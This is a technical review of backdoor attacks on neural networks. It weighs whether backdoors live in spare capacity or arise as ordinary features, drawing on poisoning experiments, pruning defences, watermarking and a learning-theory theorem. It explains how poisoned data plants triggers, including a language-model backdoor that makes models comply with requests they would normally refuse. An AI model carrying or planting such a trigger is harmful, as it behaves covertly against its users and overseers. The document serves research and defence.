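# Over-parameterisation and backdoors in neural networks

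## Backdoors, over-parameterisation and two explanations

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned rule that makes the model give an output an attacker has chosen whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, which makes the backdoor hard to notice. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack in the form that much later work starts from. In its scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a network and accepts it only if it does well on held-out test data. The attacker's network must therefore pass the customer's test and also misclassify inputs that carry the trigger. One backdoored network in the paper recognised American street signs about as well as a network without the backdoor, but it classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign.

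Researchers disagree about why backdoor attacks work so well. Neural networks today are usually over-parameterised, meaning that they have more adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) than they need to fit their training data. One explanation is that this surplus leaves part of the network's capacity unused by the task, and the network stores the trigger rule there. The other explanation, which does not require a surplus, is that training makes a network learn whatever predicts the labels, and a trigger that the attacker has tied to one label predicts that label very well.

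### Five hundred poisoned images

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with the training data. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. Suppose an attacker picks 500 of them at random, stamps a small red square on each and changes the label to "airplane". *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used almost exactly this set-up. The 500 images are the poisoned examples, and the poison fraction is 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. In a training set of five million images, the same 500 would make a poison fraction of 0.01%.

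Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the labels. It treats an image of a frog with a red square and the label "airplane" like any other example, and nothing in the procedure singles out the square.

Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without the square, that the model labels correctly. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering 20 attacks and 32 defences, reports 93.65% for one common image network trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, so an attacker would want to stay close to that. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's chosen label. It makes sense to leave out the 1,000 test images that really are airplanes, since "airplane" is already the correct label for them. If the model then labels 8,550 of the other 9,000 stamped images as airplanes, the attack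 success rate is 95%. Some papers also report the share of triggered images that still get their *true* label. This figure falls as the attack gets stronger, but it isn't always 100% minus the attack success rate, because the model may also label a stamped frog as a cat.

Gu and colleagues achieved nearly perfect clean accuracy and attack success on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tested all 90 pairs of source and target digits. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without a backdoor, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not get the attacker's label. However, the poison fractions were much higher than in the CIFAR-10 example, and the lowest they single out as successful is 10%.

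### What "over-parameterised" can mean

People discussing backdoors and network size tend to conflate the number of parameters, the ratio of parameters to training data, and the richness of the functions that the model can fit. A small version of the Inception image network has 1,649,402 parameters, or about 33 for every CIFAR-10 training image. Removing half the images would double this ratio without changing the network.

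Richness is harder to define. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) distinguish representational capacity, the set of functions that a network can produce with some setting of its parameters, from effective capacity, the set that a given training procedure can reach. One measure of effective capacity is effective model complexity, which *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) defines as the largest number of examples that a training procedure fits with roughly zero error. By this definition, capacity depends on the training procedure and the data as well as the network.

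*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that, once a network is large enough to fit its data perfectly in many ways, adding parameters mainly enlarges the volume of "flat" solutions and so makes them easier for training to find. In a flat solution, small changes to the weights barely affect the fit. Doubling the parameters therefore need not double the capacity a network uses. The capacity explanation of backdoors depends on spare capacity, which is the ability to fit further rules without changing behaviour on ordinary data, and parameter counts are at best a rough proxy for it.

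### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the classic demonstration that ordinary networks have a lot of spare capacity, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks with the settings unchanged. The labels now had no connection to the pictures, so there was no pattern to learn. The small Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, and training took only a modest factor longer than with the true labels. It scored 9.78% on test images, about the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, with well over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

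A short theorem in the same paper shows that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can, in principle, reproduce any labelling of *n* distinct examples with *d* input values each. The construction first projects each image onto a single number. It then gives each image a hidden unit that switches on just below that image's number and stays on for all higher numbers. Going from the lowest number to the highest, one can set each unit's output weight so that its image gets the assigned label, because later units don't affect earlier images. For CIFAR-10 as Zhang and colleagues cropped it, this takes about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

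The theorem shows that certain functions exist, but training may not find them. AlexNet, an older image network, fitted 99.82% of the random labels on CIFAR-10. With weight decay (a penalty on large weights), it failed to converge on them. The parameter count and the ratio were the same in both runs, and only the effective capacity differed.

The experiment mattered at the time because the textbook account held that models generalise well when they draw on a simple class of functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still interprets the result that way, as a case where the learning algorithm generalises well without a simple model class. For backdoors, the first implication is that a network that can fit 50,000 arbitrary labels can easily fit 500. Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted the random labels while still learning from the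 rest, and test error rose steadily as the share of random labels grew.

Arpit and colleagues found that with some noise examples mixed into MNIST, the best validation performance required a larger network than on clean data. They hypothesised that extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it learns about the real data, which is very nearly the capacity explanation of backdoors. The trend also appeared on CIFAR-10 when they replaced input images with noise, but not when they randomised labels. Randomised labels are arguably the closer analogue of poisoned examples, so I think the support is partial at best.

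### Memorised examples and stored rules

Fitting random labels is different from having a backdoor. The networks trained on random labels did no better than chance on new images, so what they had learned did not generalise. A backdoor does work on new images, provided they contain the trigger.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, supplies a definition that makes the gap precise. For a training procedure *A*, a training set *S* and its *i*-th example, with input *x* and label *y*, the memorisation score is

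$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

The first term is the chance that a model *h* trained on the full set gives the example its label. The second is the same chance when that example is missing from training. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

If an ordinary frog photograph is mislabelled "truck", the network classifies it as a truck when it is in the training set and almost certainly as a frog when it is not, so its memorisation score is close to 1. One of the 500 stamped frogs labelled "airplane" scores much lower. If we leave it out, the network still learns from the other 499 that stamped images are airplanes, and the missing frog is in effect a triggered test image. With an attack success rate of 95%, the network will classify it as an airplane about 95% of the time,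 so its score can't be much above 0.05. By Feldman's definition, a successful backdoor of this size therefore involves almost no memorisation of individual poisoned examples.

The distinction is less clear when there are very few poisoned examples. If there is only one, deleting it deletes all the evidence for the rule. Feldman also assumes that a network's prediction on one example tends to carry over to very similar examples, so even a memorised label can generalise a little. But the distinction is clear in the cases people usually study. In one of their MNIST attacks, Gu and colleagues trained a network to label every triggered digit as the next one up, so 3 became 4 and 4 became 5. The network got only 0.56% of held-out triggered images wrong. It had to recognise both an unfamiliar digit and the trigger, which it could not have done just by memorising training images.

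### The capacity explanation

Gu and colleagues introduced their attack with a picture of two networks side by side, one doing the intended task and one looking for the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. An attacker usually can't change the architecture, but they showed that a single standard network could do both tasks. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) later formalised this intuition of two classifiers in one as a measure called memorisation capacity.

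The weak form of the claim is hard to deny. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), a survey, notes that the attack implicitly assumes a model flexible enough to learn both the original task and the backdoor. The strong form adds that surplus capacity is what makes networks vulnerable. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on detecting backdoors, says that a network far too large for its task has many parameters that the task does not critically need, and that these give a backdoor "wiggle room" to fit in without hurting the main task. The report makes this point to explain why inspecting a network's weights can miss a backdoor, since its trace gets lost among redundant parameters.

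Gu and colleagues found filters dedicated to the trigger in the first layer of their MNIST networks, and groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their street-sign network that were active only when the trigger was present. I don't think these early findings settle much, even though they look like direct evidence. They show that the networks contained trigger detectors, but a network that has learned to spot cat ears may well have neurons for cat ears too. Support for the strong form would require showing that the network did not need those neurons for anything else.

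### The feature explanation

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, so "contains a red square" is a feature just as "contains cat ears" is. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on inputs with that feature changes when one more training example has it. To estimate this for the red square, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the poisoned CIFAR-10 set. The more poisoned examples a network was trained on, the further its output on images with the square moved towards the attacker's label, while its output on clean images did not shift.

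A trigger can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary feature. Networks trained on ImageNet with hats pasted onto correctly labelled cat pictures leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared. A tennis ball works as a trigger for the class "tennis ball" even when nobody has altered the data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports more widespread examples, in which patches and phrases consistently flip the output of downloaded models that had not been poisoned. If trigger-like weaknesses appear where no attacker has stored anything, ordinary feature learning is enough to produce them. Planted backdoors may still arise differently, and these examples don't show that a trigger rule takes up no capacity.

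The two explanations differ only in whether capacity is ever in short supply. Under both, a network needs capacity to represent any rule and some reason to learn it.

### Where the predictions differ

1. Cutting capacity. If the trigger rule occupies room that the ordinary task leaves free, then taking away the free room should destroy the backdoor first, while clean accuracy holds up. On the feature explanation there is no reason for the trigger to go first. A red square is about the simplest thing in the picture, and a cramped network might hold on to it longer than to the difference between cats and dogs. One complication is that training a smaller network, removing neurons after training and adding weight decay all cut capacity, but in different senses.

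2. Timing. Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn simple, shared patterns first and fit noise afterwards. If a network treats poisoned examples as exceptions to be stored, it should fit them late in training; if the trigger is a strong feature, it should fit them early, and Wu and colleagues do list rapid learning among the phenomena of backdoor training. The capacity explanation could survive early learning, since a claim about where a rule ends up implies nothing definite about when it got there.

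3. Trigger strength. On a pure capacity account a trigger needs only to be something that the network can tell apart from ordinary data, and past that point making it bolder should change little. The feature explanation predicts a trade-off in which a fainter trigger needs more poisoned examples. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, treat poison fraction and trigger strength as the attacker's two-part budget and solve the case of a single quadratic neuron exactly. They find that feature learning, in which training reshapes the internal features themselves, substantially lowers the trigger strength needed at small poison fractions. A lone neuron has no idle neighbours to hide a rule in, although it may still have input directions that the task doesn't use.

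4. Deleting examples. Had the network stored 500 separate exceptions, each deletion followed by retraining would remove one of them and leave the rest. If it has learned a feature, deleting a few poisoned examples should do almost nothing until too few remain to support the rule. In an attack with a 5% poison fraction, Khaddaj and colleagues found that networks trained on random halves of the data gave the same output on triggered images however many poisoned examples the half happened to contain. Only with smaller subsets, 30% of the data, did the number start to matter. Deleting nearly all of the poison is less informative, because both explanations expect retraining to cure the network. When Khaddaj and colleagues removed the examples that their detector ranked as most suspicious in a 1.5% attack and retrained, accuracy on triggered images, counted against the true labels, went from 19.90%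 to 85.06%.

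## Pruning experiments: are backdoors stored in idle neurons?

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network, either whole neurons or single weights. Engineers first used it to reduce the computation needed to run networks, and found they could often delete a large share of a network with little loss of accuracy. Pruning is also a fairly direct test of the capacity explanation. If that explanation is right, pruning should remove the backdoor before it reduces clean accuracy.

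The idea came from the trigger neurons that Gu and colleagues had found in the last convolutional layer of their street-sign network. Unlike the MNIST networks, this one had no first-layer filters dedicated to the trigger. They suspected this was partly because the sticker appeared at many sizes and angles, so the network had to build up its detector over several layers.

They also amplified the trigger neurons and retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs. With a twentyfold amplification, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell from 61.6% to 45.1%, so the neurons contributed to the backdoor. Accuracy on clean Swedish signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%. Amplifying a completely silent neuron should change nothing, so this second drop suggests that the neurons were mostly, but not completely, idle on clean signs.

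### Deleting the least active neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built a defence on the observation. They wrote that the success of backdoor attacks "implies that the victim DNNs have spare learning capacity" (DNNs are deep neural networks). The defender runs the suspect network on clean validation data, records each neuron's average activation (the strength of its output), and deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. The defender measures accuracy on clean data after each deletion and stops when it falls below a chosen threshold. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, but Liu and colleagues could track it alongside clean accuracy.

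They tried this on the last convolutional layer of three networks. One recognised the faces of 1,283 people, and a particular pair of sunglasses made it identify the wearer as someone the attacker had chosen. Another recognised spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it output the next digit up. It was trained on 3,000 clean recordings and 300 poisoned ones. The last was a street-sign detector with a Post-it note as the trigger. Half of its training data was poisoned, because every image also appeared as a copy with the trigger added and a random wrong label.

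The table gives attack success rates before any defence, after pruning until clean accuracy fell by more than 4%, after fine-tuning (further training on clean data), and after pruning followed by fine-tuning.

| Network | No defence | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Street signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

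The street-sign figures are hard to compare with the others because any wrong label on a triggered sign counted as a success for the attacker. With both steps together, clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points.

Pruning went through roughly the same phases in all three networks. The first neurons removed responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them didn't change clean accuracy or attack success. Once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, attack success collapsed while clean accuracy held up. Further pruning then reduced clean accuracy too.

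This is what the capacity explanation predicts. It also adds to the earlier finding that trigger detectors exist by showing that the networks could do their ordinary task without them. But most of the idle neurons were unrelated to the backdoor, so these networks had much more spare capacity than the trigger rule used. A considerably narrower layer might have been enough for both the ordinary task and the trigger rule.

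A neuron can also be idle on clean inputs without being spare. A trigger detector is inactive when there is no trigger, just as a cat-ear detector is inactive on photographs of trucks. If a defender ranked neurons by activity on a validation set without any cats, the cat-ear detectors would be among the first pruned. The feature explanation therefore also predicts that trigger neurons will be inactive on clean inputs. To show that the trigger rule had moved into vacant neurons, one would need to know what those neurons would have done in a network trained without poisoned data.

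The results for fine-tuning are also mixed. Liu and colleagues argued that fine-tuning on clean data fails because training only adjusts neurons that respond to at least one input, and the trigger neurons don't respond to clean inputs. This fits the street-sign network, where fine-tuning alone barely weakened the backdoor, but not the face network, where it reduced attack success from 100% to 0%. Either the trigger neurons in the face network responded somewhat to clean faces, or changes elsewhere in the network stopped them from affecting the output.

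### Backdoors that share neurons with the task

Liu and colleagues also produced backdoored networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. Deleting idle neurons did not protect these networks well without lowering clean accuracy too much. Backdoors are therefore sometimes, but not always, stored in idle neurons.

The broader claim about spare capacity is still consistent with this result. The shared neurons had room to represent two rules because a neuron's output varies in strength and can carry more information than "on" or "off". But if busy neurons can have spare capacity, looking for quiet ones is not a reliable way to find it, which makes the claim harder to test.

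More recent work suggests that ordinary data poisoning can also produce backdoors that share neurons with the clean task. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studied spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses, under a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example keeps its correct label. The experimenters deleted neurons in order of their firing rate on clean data and stopped when clean accuracy had dropped by 4 percentage points. In three of the combinations of dataset and network, attack success did not change. The two largest drops were 25 and 28 points, with standard errors of 14 and 27, so they may well be noise.

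The paper's explanation is that a clean-label attack never touches the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean examples already use. This explanation is incomplete, because the sunglasses backdoor also came from poisoned data alone, and pruning removed it. The correct labels may matter more. In a clean-label attack, the trigger appears alongside real features of the target class, so the network may learn it as one more feature of that class.

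### Watermarks

A company that sells a network may be able to use the network's spare capacity to help prove that a suspicious copy is its own. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) proposed doing this with a backdoor, and they said that over-parameterisation makes backdoors possible. They collected 100 abstract images, gave each a random label, and trained a network on them together with the ordinary data. An unrelated network would match those labels only about as often as chance, so a network that reproduces them is probably a copy.

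The watermark barely changed test accuracy, which was 93.81% with it and 93.42% without it on CIFAR-10, and 66.51% and 66.64% on ImageNet. The watermarked networks gave all 100 abstract images their assigned labels, while the CIFAR-10 network without the watermark did so for 7.

This is good evidence that these networks could take on extra rules with little loss of accuracy. It is weaker evidence about backdoors in the sense of a rule tied to a trigger, because the 100 images have no pattern in common, and knowing 99 of the labels doesn't help with the last one. The network must memorise each image separately, much as in the random-label experiment but with far fewer images. Adi and colleagues used the same 18-layer architecture throughout, so they did not test whether a smaller network would have done worse.

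When Adi and colleagues trained the watermark in from the start, it survived fine-tuning on the original task, and the ImageNet network still gave all 100 watermark labels afterwards. The watermark was weaker after a change of task, and an ImageNet network retrained on CIFAR-10 kept only 24 of the labels. In one experiment they added a second watermark and then fine-tuned the network, and accuracy on the first watermark went up. They thought this might mean that the network represents the watermark images in much the same way as its ordinary data. That is close to the opposite of storing the watermark in neurons that ordinary images don't activate, although a watermark stored that way would also be expected to survive fine-tuning.

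### Deleting the smallest weights

Four years after *Fine-Pruning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Quarantine*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data poisoned, using a small coloured patch as the trigger. They then deleted the 20% of weights closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, retrained on the same poisoned data, and repeated this many times. Up to about 90% sparsity (90% of the weights deleted), clean accuracy and attack success both stayed high. Beyond 99%, clean accuracy collapsed while attack success remained high. One heavily pruned network had an attack success rate of 94.49% and a clean accuracy of 11.38%.

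These two numbers might only mean that pruning broke the network. A network that gave every CIFAR-10 image the attacker's label would have similar scores, with a clean accuracy of 10% and an attack success rate of 100%. Another of their experiments is evidence against this explanation. They searched for a small patch that would make such a pruned network give 100 clean images the attacker's label, and found one somewhat larger than the real 25-pixel trigger. If the network always gave that label, hardly any patch would have been needed.

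Deleting weights at random did not produce a network with only the backdoor left, and neither did deleting 40% per round instead of 20%. Training the pruned network for a few more steps on the poisoned data weakened its backdoor. Chen and colleagues concluded that the backdoor depended mostly on which weights remained.

Part of the conflict with *Fine-Pruning* comes from the order of deletion, and both results could be true of the same network. In a made-up network with two neurons, one neuron detects a trigger using a single weight of 5 on a corner pixel. That pixel is always black (0) in clean images, so the neuron outputs 0, but when the trigger sets the pixel to 1, the neuron outputs 5. The other neuron detects an ordinary shape using 100 weights of 0.1 on pixels that average 0.5 in clean images, so it outputs about 5 on those images. If we prune the neurons that are least active on clean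 images first, the trigger neuron is the first to go. If we prune the smallest weights first, the shape neuron loses all 100 of its weights before the trigger neuron loses its one.

Real trigger detectors need not look like this, but some other work suggests that they may. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) describes a defence for intrusion-detection systems that looks for abnormally strong paths through the neural network, on the grounds that triggers often produce them. The evidence is preliminary, and the paper lists stronger experiments as future work.

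The experiments also differ in retraining. Liu and colleagues deleted neurons from a finished network, which tests where the trigger rule was stored in that network. Chen and colleagues retrained on poisoned data after every round, so the network could relearn the rule in the remaining weights. Their experiment is closer to a test of how small a network can be and still hold the rule, and it seems that a very small one can. This counts against the idea that shrinking a network removes the backdoor first. It fits better with the feature explanation, according to which a bright patch is among the easiest things in the data to learn. It doesn't refute the claim that backdoors use spare capacity, though, because almost any network would have room for a rule that needs so few weights.

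### Deleting the most sensitive neurons

If the trigger rule is that small, a better way of choosing neurons should remove it with far fewer deletions. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, ranked neurons by how much a small change to them can damage the network. They scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down by a limited fraction, choosing the changes that most increased the error on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors under these changes than a normal network did, and most of the misclassified images received the attacker's label, although none contained the trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to trigger neurons, which barely activate on clean images but can be activated by a small increase in their weights or bias.

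To find these neurons, they gave each of the *n* neurons a mask *m* between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept), and solved

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

*w* and *b* are the weights and biases, *L* is the error on clean images, and ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's weights, or its bias, by that neuron's own factor. The first term keeps the network accurate. The second is the error under the worst changes δ and ξ of at most ε, so minimising it tends to shut down the neurons where small changes increase the error most. α sets the balance between the two terms. After solving for the masks, Wu and Wang deleted every neuron whose mask was below 0.2.

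With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, the method reduced attack success to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 3.98% for the other, while clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.47 percentage points. Fine-Pruning, tested on the same networks, did about as well on some attacks but left attack success at 65.39% when the trigger was a random pattern blended into the image. The first method reduced that attack's success from 100% to 0.46% by deleting 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons, or about 5%. In a small MNIST network, deleting two neurons in the second layer was enough. Fine-Pruning only deletes neurons in the last convolutional layer, so its failures here may be due as much to that restriction as to its focus on idle neurons.

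Wu and Wang used clean images to choose which neurons to prune, then deleted them without retraining the rest. Their results are therefore fairly strong evidence that a small set of neurons can be essential to a backdoor and nearly dispensable for the ordinary task. Chen and colleagues seem to have misread the method when they objected that it relied on fine-tuning with clean data, which would make it impossible to tell whether pruning had removed the backdoor.

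Even if only a few neurons carry a backdoor, they aren't necessarily separate from the ones the network needs for clean inputs. When Wu and Wang learned the masks without the worst-case changes, deleting a little over 5% of the neurons still disabled the backdoor, but clean accuracy began to fall because the ranking mixed trigger neurons with useful ones. MobileNet-V2, which they describe as a low-capacity network, also learned a backdoor when they planted one. They could remove it by pruning, but clean accuracy dropped sharply once they deleted more than 5% of the neurons, perhaps because the smaller network had less capacity to spare.

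### Language models

Researchers still compare new defences with both of these neuron-pruning methods, for example in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026). They have also begun to study where backdoors sit in language models, where the answers are less clear. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) tried six ways of deleting attention heads, the components that let a language model relate words to one another. A ranking based on gradients, which measure how the error responds to small changes, worked best when the trigger was a type of sentence structure. Two other rankings, one using reinforcement learning and one using uncertainty estimates, did better when the trigger was a style of writing. If the best ranking depends on the trigger, language models may not store all backdoors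 in the same kind of place.

*ToxScreen* (2026) tested more directly whether backdoors are stored in a separate location. Its hypothesis was that a model's general abilities are spread widely while a backdoor may be concentrated, so pruning the right parts should damage the backdoor more than those abilities. The experiments measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which the unpruned models scored about 0.58.

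One backdoor made models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Deleting half of the attention heads cut its success rate from about 21% to 10%, and deleting half of the MLP layers (the blocks that process each word separately) cut it to about 7%. MMLU scores fell less, to between 0.43 and 0.45, roughly three quarters of the original. The paper presents this as support for the hypothesis. Another backdoor changed the sentiment of the model's output. The same kinds of pruning cut its success rate from 46% to about 26% and the MMLU score to about 0.44, which the paper calls a comparable loss.

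MMLU questions have four options, so guessing alone gives a score of 0.25. In the second pair, the model kept 76% of its total score but only about 58% of the part above guessing. That is almost the same as the 57% of its success rate that the backdoor kept, so the two losses are comparable. The same correction weakens the evidence that the refusal backdoor was concentrated in the deleted parts. The models kept roughly 55% to 60% of their above-chance score, while that backdoor kept 48% of its success rate after attention heads were deleted and 33% after MLP layers were deleted. Some concentration remains, mainly in the MLP layers, but the separation is far less clean than in the 2018 face network.

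## The theorem that ties backdoors to memorisation capacity

The pruning experiments looked for spare capacity in particular trained networks. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum asked more generally whether a backdoor is possible at all for a given class of models and kind of data. If the memorisation capacity for that class and data is zero, no backdoor attack can succeed by their definition. If it is one or more, some attack does.

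### What counts as an attack

Manoj and Blum consider a learner that chooses from a fixed class of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers or all settings of a network's weights. Each classifier labels inputs +1 or −1, and they assume that some classifier *c* in the class labels every ordinary input correctly.

A patch function takes an input and returns the same input with the trigger added. It must not change the true label, so *c*(patch(*x*)) = *c*(*x*) for ordinary inputs. For example, if the trigger is a red square, an image of a frog with the square added is still labelled "frog". Without this condition, an attacker's patch could replace the frog with an airplane, and a model that answered "airplane" would be correct.

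The attacker knows the distribution *D* of ordinary inputs and the correct classifier *c*, and picks a target label *t*, a patch function and a number *m*. The attacker then draws *m* random inputs whose true label is not *t*, patches them, labels them *t* and adds them to the clean training data. For the attack to succeed, the class must contain a classifier that makes no mistakes on the combined training set. The learner must also, with probability at least 1 − δ, end up with a classifier *g* for which

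$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\,g(\mathrm{patch}(x))=t\;\big|\;c(x)\neq t\,\big]\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon$$

In other words, the attack success rate must be at least 1 − ε however many clean examples the learner collects. With enough of them, *g* will also have high clean accuracy.

Manoj and Blum assume that the learner uses empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing a classifier that makes as few training errors as any other in the class. The rule doesn't specify how to find such a classifier or which to choose if several tie, so the attacker's guarantee has to hold for all of them.

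### A backdoor in three coordinates

For example, suppose each input consists of three numbers. The first, *x*₁, is between 0.2 and 1 or between −1 and −0.2. The second, *x*₂, can be anything from −1 to 1, and the third, *x*₃, is always 0 in ordinary data. The true label is the sign of *x*₁.

A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. The weights (1, 0, 0) reproduce the true labels. The trigger adds 2 to *x*₃, which doesn't affect the true label. The attacker's target label is +1.

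| Input | True label | Score with weights (1, 0, 0) | Score with weights (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean positive (0.6, 0.3, 0) | +1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clean negative (−0.5, 0.3, 0) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Triggered negative (−0.5, 0.3, 2) | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

With weights (1, 0, 1), the score of any clean input is still *x*₁, because *x*₃ is 0. The score of a triggered negative is *x*₁ + 2, which is between 1 and 1.8 and therefore positive. Clean accuracy and attack success are both 100%.

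These two sets of weights fit clean training data equally well, because nothing in that data constrains the third weight. If the attacker adds the poisoned example (−0.5, 0.3, 2) with the label +1, the weights (1, 0, 0) misclassify it. If the first two weights stay at 1 and 0, the third must be above 0.25 to fit the example. A third weight of 0.3 would be enough, but triggered inputs with *x*₁ below −0.6 would still get their true label. As the attacker adds more poisoned examples, some will have *x*₁ close to −1. The third weight then has to be close to 0.5 or higher, and anything above 0.5 gives a complete backdoor.

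Both explanations of backdoors fit this example. The third weight is spare because it has no effect on ordinary inputs. Deleting it would remove only the backdoor, as Liu and colleagues hoped to do by deleting idle neurons. But the learner also uses *x*₃, like *x*₁, because it helps predict the training labels.

### The definition and the two theorems

Memorisation capacity measures how much freedom of this kind a class has. Take *k* non-empty sets of inputs, *X*₁ to *X*ₖ, with no input in more than one set. The class can memorise these sets on top of *c* if, for every way of assigning a label *b*ᵢ to each set, it contains a classifier *g* with

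$$g(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all }x\in X_i,\ i=1,\dots,k,\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}[g(x)=c(x)]=1$$

The memorisation capacity is the largest *k* for which such sets exist. The second condition means that *g* almost never disagrees with the correct classifier on ordinary data. Since each set can take either label without violating this condition, ordinary inputs must have zero probability of falling in any of them, which is why Manoj and Blum call the sets irrelevant.

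For backdoors, the capacity counts only sets that a trigger can produce, meaning all the inputs of one class after patching. The triggered negatives in the three-coordinate example are one such set. Weights (1, 0, 1) label the whole set +1, weights (1, 0, 0) label it −1, and both give the same predictions on clean inputs. The capacity is therefore at least one.

"Memorise" means something different in this theorem than in Feldman's work, where it concerned the label of a single training example. Here, one unit of capacity is enough to label a whole set of inputs, which may be infinite.

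Memorisation capacity lies between zero and the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. A class that memorises *k* sets can label one point from each in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least *k*. Capacity can reach both limits. A class with a single classifier has capacity zero. If every ordinary input is at the origin, linear classifiers with boundaries through the origin can use all *d* dimensions to memorise other inputs, so their capacity equals their VC dimension of *d*.

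The main result is in two parts, Theorems 9 and 10 of the paper. If the capacity for a given family of triggers is at least one, an attack exists, and a number of poisoned examples of the order of

$$m\;\sim\;\frac{\mathrm{VC}+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough for it to succeed. If the capacity is zero, no attack can succeed. With a capacity of at least *k*, the attacker can plant *k* backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label.

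The proof that non-zero capacity is sufficient starts from the definition, which guarantees that some classifier fits both the clean and the poisoned examples. A learner that minimises training error must therefore choose a classifier with no training errors. By a standard result in learning theory, a classifier that makes no mistakes on enough random examples will, with high probability, make few mistakes on new ones from the same source. Manoj and Blum apply this result to the clean and poisoned examples separately, so the number of poisoned examples doesn't need to grow with the number of clean ones. Manoj's doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), presents this work as part of PAC learning, the study of "probably approximately correct" guarantees like this one.

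To prove necessity, suppose an attack succeeds. If ordinary inputs sometimes fell among the triggered ones, the backdoored classifier would get them wrong, which would keep its error on ordinary data above some fixed level. The triggered inputs must therefore have zero probability under the ordinary data distribution. The correct classifier gives them one label and the backdoored classifier gives them the other, so the class can memorise them and its capacity is at least one.

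This second half follows almost directly from the definitions. A backdoor that leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged requires a class with two members that agree on ordinary inputs and disagree on triggered ones, and a capacity of at least one means much the same thing. So the theorem establishes the weak form of the capacity explanation, that a backdoor requires some memorisation capacity. It does not establish whether surplus parameters provide that capacity.

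### Capacity depends on the data and the triggers

If ordinary data fill only *s* of the *d* input dimensions, linear classifiers have a memorisation capacity of at least *d* − *s*. The proof repeats the *x*₃ construction for each unused direction, giving each its own trigger and a weight large enough to outweigh any score that a clean input can have. In the example, *d* is 3 and *s* is 2, so the capacity is at least one. If *x*₂ were also always 0, there would be room for two separate backdoors. The attack also works on features computed from the input, provided that ordinary data leave some feature at zero and the trigger moves that feature in a consistent direction without changing the features already in use.

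When *d* is large enough, the attacker doesn't even need to know which directions are unused. A trigger pointing in a random direction will usually work once *d* is of the order of

$$\frac{s\,\log(s/\delta)}{\gamma^{2}}$$

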